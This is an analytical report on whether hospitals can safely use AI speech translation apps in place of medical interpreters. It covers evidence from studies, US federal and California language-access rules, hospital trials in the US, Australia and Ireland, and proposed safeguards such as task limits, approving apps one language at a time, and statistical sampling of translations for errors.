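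This reply is especially strong for intimate subjects when the alternative is a relative. A woman can't safely answer a question about violence at home if her husband is interpreting. A teenager may not want a parent to translate questions about sex. In these situations, an app that makes some mistakes in Spanish could be much better than a fluent relative. A rule that reserves sensitive conversations for humans should therefore specify professional interpreters. Some patients do prefer a relative, though. One person in Germany told Kreienbrinck and colleagues that their mother felt more comfortable having her child convey intimate things than speaking into a device.

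Lopez Vera, who expressly leaves aside whether AI can be better than no interpreting, doesn't deny any of this and accepts AI as a supplement when no professional is available. The disagreement is about how clinicians will use an app once their hospital has one, and what will follow. Patients gain if clinicians use it only in consultations that would have had no interpreter. But if clinicians use it instead of calling an available interpreter, some patients get a worse service, and the hospital may later employ fewer interpreters. A clinician in the study by Ficerai-Garland and colleagues feared this.

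The Geneva clinicians suggested that the app could suit patients who often miss appointments, because the hospital would avoid paying for interpreters who weren't needed. That makes financial sense, but patients who miss appointments don't necessarily have simple problems. A depressed patient may miss appointments because of the depression, and would then get the app for a conversation that needs a human interpreter.

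Hospitals could find out which of these effects is larger by recording how many consultations across a language barrier use a professional interpreter, an app, a relative or nothing, both before and after they introduce an app. Lopez Vera's worry would carry less weight if the app mostly replaces relatives or no help at all, and more if interpreter bookings fall while the number of patients who need them stays the same. Hospitals should count each language and sensitive appointments separately, because a rise in routine use could hide a fall in interpreting where it matters most. In some countries, hospitals also have a legal duty to provide interpreters regardless of the results.

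### Tests in mental health, bad news and end-of-life care

Kreienbrinck and colleagues found no focused study of how translation tools affect trust, rapport or long-term relationships between patients and clinicians. Their own interviews don't fill this gap. Some participants had used such tools only occasionally, and people who have mostly typed phrases into a free app may underestimate what newer tools can do.

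The same group has designed a more direct test, described in *Managing Communication Challenges in Mental Health Care by Using Mobile Translation Apps* (Kreienbrinck, Hanft-Robert and colleagues, 2026). Twelve German-speaking clinicians or advanced trainees each have up to 30 minutes to interview an actor who speaks only Turkish and plays a patient with a condition such as major depression. They communicate through Mabel, an app made for health care, with no interpreter present. Two researchers then score the diagnosis, the symptoms the clinician recognised, and the clinician's reasoning and next steps, with up to two points for each of the three parts. A total of five or six counts as accurate.

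Several of the planned measures would bear on emotional conversations. The actors rate how well the clinician communicated. Two bilingual raters look for translation errors, including lost cues such as pauses, and others code eye contact and gestures from video. The researchers planned to finish collecting data in July 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

The study has no comparison group, so even excellent results couldn't show whether an interpreter would have done better. If all 12 clinicians made an accurate assessment, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%. A correct diagnosis may also be too easy a test, as it was when doctors recognised appendicitis through a poor translation. A clinician in a mental health study who hears about bad sleep and low mood will probably think of depression. The study would be more informative if some of the actors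 hinted at suicidal thoughts and the researchers counted how many clinicians noticed and asked about them.

Researchers have some evidence about whether therapy works through an interpreter, but nothing comparable for translation apps. *Building trust and relationship across language barriers* cites a meta-analysis of randomised trials of therapy for traumatised refugees, which found no difference in results between trials with and without an interpreter. The trials didn't assign patients to have an interpreter or not, so other differences between the trials could have hidden an effect, and a more recent study was less favourable.

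The research covered here on bad news and the end of life is about human interpreters, and it suggests that their work is difficult. In *Quality of Serious Illness Communication with Hospitalized Limited English Proficient Patients*, an interpreter remembers a doctor telling a woman that she was dying and needed to accept it, all of which the interpreter had to repeat. When the woman looked at the interpreter and said, "So I'm dying," the interpreter answered yes.

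The professional interpreter did not soften the doctor's words, and arguably should not have. An app could have translated them just as accurately. But the patient turned to the interpreter when she needed to be sure, and it is hard to imagine her asking a phone the same question. Only she could have told the researchers whether that made the news easier to bear.

The framework by Kokorelias and colleagues requires professional interpreters for consent, complex diagnoses, mental health, end-of-life care and other emotionally sensitive conversations. They acknowledge that most of the evidence is about written translation and that evidence on live speech is sparse. The requirement is therefore a precaution, and a reasonable one wherever an interpreter can be found in time, because a short wait usually does less harm than a badly handled conversation about dying.

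A rule against using translation apps in these conversations works poorly when no interpreter can be found. A nurse could use an app to ask a dying patient where it hurts, whether she is thirsty and whom she would like the hospital to call. Without the app, the patient couldn't tell the nurse any of this. The doctor can wait for an interpreter before discussing how long the patient has to live.

The claim about privacy would be easier to test than the one about distress. A clinic could ask consenting patients routine questions about sexual symptoms, alcohol and violence at home, and randomly assign them to answer through an app or a telephone interpreter, with no relatives in the room. If patients disclosed more through the app, the Geneva preference would have a medical benefit as well as a benefit to comfort. Bilingual staff would have to check recordings of the answers, because an answer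 mistranslated as "yes" would otherwise count as a disclosure.

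## What laws and hospitals require before an app is used

A US hospital choosing between an app and an interpreter must consider federal law as well as the evidence. Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health care on several grounds, including national origin, which can include a person's language. The ban covers hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal money, which is almost all of them. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets out their detailed duties. Most of the rule's language provisions concern human interpreters and translated documents, so hospitals largely have to work out for themselves how those provisions apply to speech translation apps.

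### The duty to offer an interpreter

The US federal regulation *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR, as in force on 20 July 2026) requires hospitals to take "reasonable steps" to give each patient with limited English proficiency meaningful access to care, along with companions such as the parents of a sick child. Language help must be free, accurate and timely, and must protect the patient's privacy and ability to make her own decisions. Whenever the rule requires interpretation, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter.

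*What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025) summarises the definition of a "qualified" interpreter, who must be proficient in both languages and follow professional ethics, including confidentiality. She must also interpret accurately and impartially, without changes, omissions or additions, and preserve the speaker's tone and emotional level. An app would have difficulty meeting this definition, since cascades lose most of the emotion in a voice and software has no professional ethics to follow. Feinberg's small test suggests that some qualified interpreters would also fall short if somebody checked every sentence. But the definition concerns an interpreter's abilities and conduct, so a single mistake or a single accurate consultation isn't enough to decide whether an interpreter or an app is qualified.

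The rule only requires hospitals to offer an interpreter, and the patient may refuse. A patient who would rather have a relative or friend interpret must ask for this in private, with a qualified interpreter present and that person out of the room. The relative or friend must agree, the hospital must document the arrangement, and relying on that person must be appropriate in the circumstances.

There is no matching procedure for a patient who prefers an app. A hospital could borrow this one to help show that the choice was really the patient's, but that would reduce the saving because an interpreter would have to join for a few minutes to confirm the choice.

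Officials who judge whether a hospital has complied with the rule must give substantial weight to how important the communication was to the patient. Directions to the radiology department presumably matter less than a warning about a blood thinner, but many conversations fall in between, and the rule doesn't list the conversations that require an interpreter.

### Does a speech app count as machine translation?

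The rule has a separate provision on machine translation, which requires a qualified human translator to review the output if the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. At least one of these conditions would probably apply to most of what a doctor tells a patient about treatment.

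It is less clear whether the provision covers speech. The HHS Office for Civil Rights describes machine translation as "text based" in *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a non-binding letter explaining the rule. Youdelman and de Kervor read "machine translation" as including speech-based translation. According to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, the proposed rule described text-based translation that sometimes has an option for audio input or output.

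An ordinary phone app fits that last description well, because it uses a cascade, which transcribes speech and then translates the text. A speech LLM that never produces a transcript fits less well, but the patient faces much the same risk, so it would be odd if her legal protection depended on this difference.

The two readings have nearly the same effect in important conversations. If the app counts as machine translation, a human must review its output, and nobody can do that before the patient hears it unless an interpreter is listening. If the app doesn't count, the hospital still has to offer a qualified interpreter. The difference matters more if the patient declines the interpreter. The hospital may still have to get the translations reviewed under the first reading, while under the second it has only general duties, such as providing accurate language help.

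Emergencies are the clearest case for using an app. The HHS Office for Civil Rights letter gives the example of an emergency medical technician who must treat someone urgently when no other language help is available. The technician may reasonably use machine translation while somebody finds a qualified interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation as soon as practicable. That check is possible only if the app keeps a record of each sentence instead of deleting it after speaking it.

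In a similar emergency, the rule also allows an untrained adult or a child to interpret temporarily, provided the interpreter who arrives later confirms or supplements what they said. Neither the rule nor the letter ranks these options, so a technician who has both a phone and the patient's bilingual ten-year-old available must choose between them.

Some summaries make the law sound stricter than it is. Haynes (2026), in *AI and Language Access in Health Care*, writes that HHS has ruled out AI as a substitute for a human interpreter in clinical, legal or consent-related contexts, and cites the 2024 letter, which contains no such general ban. The duty to offer a qualified interpreter has much the same effect in most consultations, but it allows exceptions for emergencies and for patients who refuse an interpreter. Deeana Jang, a civil rights lawyer whom Haynes interviewed, said more precisely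 that the rules clearly require a human in the loop but don't define which conversations are "critical", so each hospital has to decide.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

An executive order in March 2025 made English the official language of the United States. It applies only to federal agencies, and Youdelman and de Kervor conclude that it does not change hospitals' duties to patients.

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the parts of the 2024 rule that extended protection to gender identity. HHS confirmed in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections based on national origin. According to the Federal Register notice (2026), the rule's other provisions remain in force.

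A July 2026 change to the regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 could matter more. Title VI bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The regulations used to cover disparate impact, which is when a policy unintentionally harms one group more than others. HHS removed that coverage and now enforces Title VI only against intentional discrimination, although it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent.

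Suppose a hospital encourages all its clinics to use the same app, which works well in Spanish and badly in Burmese. The policy treats everyone alike, but Burmese speakers get worse care. A 2001 Supreme Court decision prevents patients from suing over such an effect under Title VI. Since July, they also can't rely on HHS to act on it under Title VI unless there is evidence of intent to discriminate.

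LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change is limited to Title VI. A hospital that replaced its interpreters with an app would still break the Section 1557 rule, even if it did not intend to discriminate. But Section 1557 takes its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital might argue in court that HHS can no longer require as much under Section 1557. It is uncertain whether that argument would succeed, and the duty to offer an interpreter stands unless a court accepts it.

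Enforcement is uncertain too. Youdelman told Haynes that sharp changes in federal policy had made consistent enforcement difficult. The federal government's July 2025 AI plan favours deregulation and sets no standards for automated interpreting.

States can require more than federal law does. California requires many health plans to provide free interpretation at all points of care. Its state agencies must also provide bilingual staff and translated materials when at least 5% of the people they serve speak the same non-English language. According to Haynes, neither federal nor California rules currently recognise AI as a stand-alone substitute for a qualified medical interpreter.

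### Written drafts in California

Hospitals usually pay for interpreters themselves, so they have a financial reason to look for alternatives. Youdelman and de Kervor report that neither Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people, nor most private insurers reimburse language services. Eighteen states reimburse language services under certain public programmes for people with low incomes.

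However, cheaper interpreting won't necessarily save money. Youdelman and de Kervor cite a 2017 study by Karliner and colleagues in which easier access to interpreters was associated with fewer readmissions. The estimated saving, after paying for the interpreters, was $161,404 a month per hospital. An app that costs a few cents per conversation could cost a hospital more overall if it didn't prevent those readmissions.

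Clinicians do not routinely rely on a speech app to talk to patients at any of the six California organisations described in Haynes's report for the California Health Care Foundation. Most of the organisations use or are testing AI for written translation, which a person can correct before the patient sees it. Officials at the California Health and Human Services Agency said this was the main difference from live interpreting, which leaves no time for anyone to check or fix a sentence.

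At Children's Hospital Los Angeles, about 70% of patients speak Spanish. Interpreters used to spend up to two hours translating the documents for each discharge, which limited them to about four discharges a day. Staff now paste the English text into software from Jaide Health, and an interpreter corrects the Spanish draft before the family receives it. This takes 5 to 10 minutes.

The hospital has an interpreter review every draft, which is simpler and stricter than reviewing only critical content. Haynes presents the case under the heading "Defining 'Critical' Versus 'Non-Critical' Translation", but describes no list of critical and non-critical content. Jaide's rating system sorts the interpreters' corrections into changes of style, improvements in clarity and critical errors of meaning. These categories don't determine which documents need review.

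According to Jaide's own evaluation, which used the interpreters' feedback, more than 99% of the Spanish discharge summaries were "medically acceptable". Even if that is right, the review still matters. An interpreter who spent 10 minutes on each draft could check 48 in an eight-hour day, and would see an unacceptable one less than once every two days on average. People can easily miss errors that rare when reading quickly. A hospital could test its reviewers by occasionally adding a known error to a draft to see whether they catch it before the draft leaves the hospital.

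Contra Costa Health, a county health system near San Francisco, has 11 full-time interpreters who serve hospitals, clinics and detention facilities in more than a dozen languages. Nights are especially hard to cover, and staff complain of dropped calls and old equipment. Some patients have arrived in the emergency room or in labour speaking languages that neither the staff nor a commercial telephone service could interpret.

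The county is testing tools that draft written translations within its patient record system. Its policy requires a human in the loop for all direct communication with patients. Clinicians have limited discretion in emergencies, for example to share laboratory results or treatment instructions when they can't get an interpreter.

These tests may free interpreters' time during the day, but they don't solve the problem at night. A hospital that can't find anyone who speaks Khmu, one of the languages Haynes mentions, can't find anyone to check a Khmu translation either. Requiring human review works best for Spanish, where reviewers are plentiful and apps make fewer errors. The county's requirement is hardest to meet for the patients with the fewest alternatives.

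Two of the other organisations have explicitly kept AI out of spoken interpreting. Asian Health Services in Oakland, which serves more than 50,000 patients in 14 languages, uses AI only for written material, which multilingual staff review. The Health Plan of San Joaquin also limits AI to written material. Aliados Health, a network of 14 community health centres, is setting up a committee to decide on acceptable uses and liability before its members adopt a tool. "If you sign it, it's your responsibility," one of its clinicians said of the current position.

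Clinicians might worry about liability, given past lawsuits. Youdelman and de Kervor cite 35 malpractice and negligence cases from 2005 to 2009 that involved language barriers and cost more than $5 million in total. In 32 of them, the provider had not used a competent interpreter. These cases are too old to show how a court would treat a clinician who had used a modern app.

Some clinics have already gone further than the six organisations. Haynes reports that No Barrier, which sells an AI interpreter for clinical care, lists more than 150 sites in 12 states. Customers of another company, Opalite Health, use its software in clinical discussions. The software flags riskier conversations for a human, who can correct translations as they happen. Opalite also cites a study with Johns Hopkins Medicine in which its translations were better than those of certified interpreters. Haynes took these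 descriptions largely from the companies' materials and interviews, so they show that clinics are buying the software but are weak evidence that it is safe.

### Three levels of risk

Haynes proposes a hypothetical framework to make such decisions more consistent.

| Human interpreter required | AI with human review | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to surgery, end-of-life discussions, mental health visits, serious emergencies, new cancer diagnoses | Discharge instructions for complex conditions, preparation for procedures, routine primary care follow-up | Scheduling, directions, portal messages about non-urgent issues, general health campaigns |

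This is more useful than a single rule for all conversations, but some of the examples are questionably placed. Portal messages are the clearest problem, because a message written in Vietnamese has to be translated before anyone knows whether it is urgent. A mistranslated description of chest pain could end up in the queue for routine questions. The hospital could use AI alone for its own standard messages, but patients' messages need a safer method of translation.

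Routine follow-up raises a similar difficulty. Haynes gives an example of a clinician who asks "Any new issues?" The question is simple, but the patient could say anything in reply, and patients' speech caused most of the problems in Geneva. Haynes recommends ready access to an interpreter for live conversations at this level, which is sensible as long as the clinician recognises when to call one.

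A strict reading would also stop doctors from using an app in a serious emergency, when they may have the least time to find an interpreter. If a patient may be having a stroke, for example, the doctor needs to know at once when the symptoms began. The 2024 HHS letter handles this better because it allows the technician to start with an app while somebody looks for an interpreter.

Even with "AI alone", Haynes expects someone to validate the standard administrative texts once, after which the hospital can reuse them. This resembles BabelDr's approach, except that AI writes the first draft of each fixed phrase.

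### Monash Health and St James's Hospital

The Australian network Monash Health is developing a speech translation tool with the company Heidi and testing it in consultations, on wards and in other conversations with patients and families. The trial should help Monash find out which everyday communication the tool can support. Professional interpreters will continue to work at Monash, especially in complex care and sensitive conversations.

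Lagonsin reports several aims for the trial, including fewer misunderstandings and better shared decisions, but no outcome measures. If Monash measures only how often clinicians use the tool and whether they like it, it will count consultations with unnoticed mistranslations as successes. Heidi is also helping to evaluate its own product, so it would be useful for interpreters outside the project to check a random sample of the conversations.

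St James's Hospital in Dublin was at an earlier stage in the summer of 2026, when it asked IT companies for quotations. Mc Donagh (2026), in *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*, reports that the hospital booked interpreters 9,382 times in 2025, about 26 times a day. Most assignments took less than an hour, and the vast majority required an interpreter in person. Ukrainian, Russian, Romanian, Portuguese and Polish accounted for 70% of the bookings.

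The hospital requires the tool to be easy to use, translate well in a medical context, and comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It wants staff to have immediate access to the tool when they urgently need to make themselves understood, and to use it in short appointments for quick questions about patients' medical histories.

The bookings suggest that many patients speak languages with plenty of training data, which is encouraging. But taking a medical history is harder than it sounds, because even a quick question about an allergy or a previous operation can affect the care that follows if the answer is mistranslated. Miri and Goldstein used a video interpreter for the history in their neurology study. St James's could reduce the risk by asking patients to show their medicine boxes or a written list, and by calling an interpreter if an answer is unclear or would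 change the treatment.

"Good translation in a medical context" also needs a definition before a hospital can hold a supplier to it. The contract could set a maximum rate of clinically significant errors for each language, measured on the hospital's own questions and on recorded answers from patients. Without such a limit, competing suppliers can all promise high quality, and the hospital may choose between them on price.

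### Which safeguards have support?

Some of the safeguards are legal duties that would apply even if the apps translated perfectly, while others are sensible precautions that few researchers have tested.

| Safeguard | US federal rules | Evidence from studies | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on tasks | The importance of the conversation counts, but there is no list of tasks | Few tests in emotional or high-risk conversations | Caution |
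| Limits on languages | No list of approved languages for apps | Error rates differ widely between languages | Evidence |
| Staff training | Hospitals must train staff in language access procedures | Some clinicians found that practice helped | Law in part, otherwise caution |
| Patient's consent | The patient may refuse an interpreter | Patients value the choice | Law and caution |
| Privacy | Hospitals must protect patients' information | Some patients and clinicians worry about stored data | Law |
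| Access to an interpreter | Hospitals must offer a qualified one | Clinicians in Geneva sometimes had to call one in | Law and evidence |
| Checks of understanding | No specific duty | Such checks reveal errors that satisfaction ratings miss | Evidence |
| Error reporting | Larger providers need a complaints procedure | Little direct testing | Caution |

Officials at the California agency told Haynes that accuracy figures are more useful when suppliers break them down by language and type of content. A hospital should therefore approve an app one language at a time, and separately for what clinicians say and what patients say. Monash is starting with 10 languages. Tallaght University Hospital in Dublin needed interpreters in 64 languages over 17 months, according to Mc Donagh, so even if an app worked well in 10 languages, a hospital like that would still need interpreters for the other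 54.

The federal rule requires hospitals that use telephone or video interpreters to train staff to set up and operate the equipment. It doesn't require equivalent training for translation apps, which are easier to start but much easier to misuse. Training should cover when to stop using the app as well as how to speak to it. Haynes also recommends training interpreters to supervise AI and check its quality. Interpreters could also play clinicians fluent translations that contain a serious error, to teach them not to judge accuracy by how a translation sounds.

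If the hospital asks for consent through the app and the app mistranslates the explanation, the patient's agreement isn't informed. The hospital should therefore prepare the explanation in advance, have a qualified translator check it, and record it for patients who can't read. It should tell the patient that the app can make mistakes, that she can have an interpreter free of charge, and roughly how long she would have to wait. A patient who would have to wait four hours for an interpreter may feel she has to accept the app, and the law requires language help to be timely. The 2024 letter recommends a warning about errors for translated documents that no human has reviewed, and extending it to speech is a reasonable precaution. But a warning doesn't help the patient detect an error, so it can't replace the other safeguards.

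Privacy rules can exclude an app that did well in a study. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a company that handles patients' information for a hospital normally has to sign a contract accepting responsibility for protecting it. Haynes reports that Google won't sign one for its free translation app and Apple won't sign one for translation through AirPods, both of which appear in the evaluations described earlier. Hospitals can get such a contract for Google's or Microsoft's cloud translation services, but they would then need to check whether the cloud version translates as well as the app that researchers tested.

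Privacy can also conflict with safety. If the app deletes a conversation, nobody can check the translation afterwards, but a stored conversation could leak. A hospital could keep recordings for a short, fixed period, restrict access to the people who check translations, and let patients refuse recording without losing access to the app.

Access to an interpreter is of little use if the connection fails, as it often does at Contra Costa. A hospital should measure how long it takes to reach an interpreter in each language at three in the morning and tell clinicians the results, so they can decide whether to wait or begin with the app.

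A demonstration is often a safer check of understanding than a spoken answer, because it doesn't pass through the app again. After explaining a new prescription, a nurse can hand the patient her medicine boxes and ask her to set out tomorrow's tablets. If the app has turned two tablets into twelve, the nurse will see the patient set out twelve. A patient can't demonstrate an instruction such as "Call us if you get a fever", so for these the hospital could use a written sheet that a translator has already checked.

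Complaints are a poor way to find translation errors, since a patient who received a fluent but wrong instruction has no reason to complain. Haynes recommends that contracts with California's public health plans require reports on how often providers use AI, in which languages, and what incidents occur. Every use should be counted because ten reported errors in 100 conversations is a much higher rate than ten in 100,000. But clinicians can report only the errors they notice, so the hospital also needs bilingual reviewers to check a random sample of conversations.

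The sample has to be fairly large. If reviewers check $n$ instructions and find no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming that the errors are independent. After 300 flawless instructions, the rate could still be 1%. A busy hospital might collect 300 in Spanish within days but need months in Burmese. Until then, it could have interpreters listen to the Burmese conversations live, or use the app in that language only when no interpreter is available.
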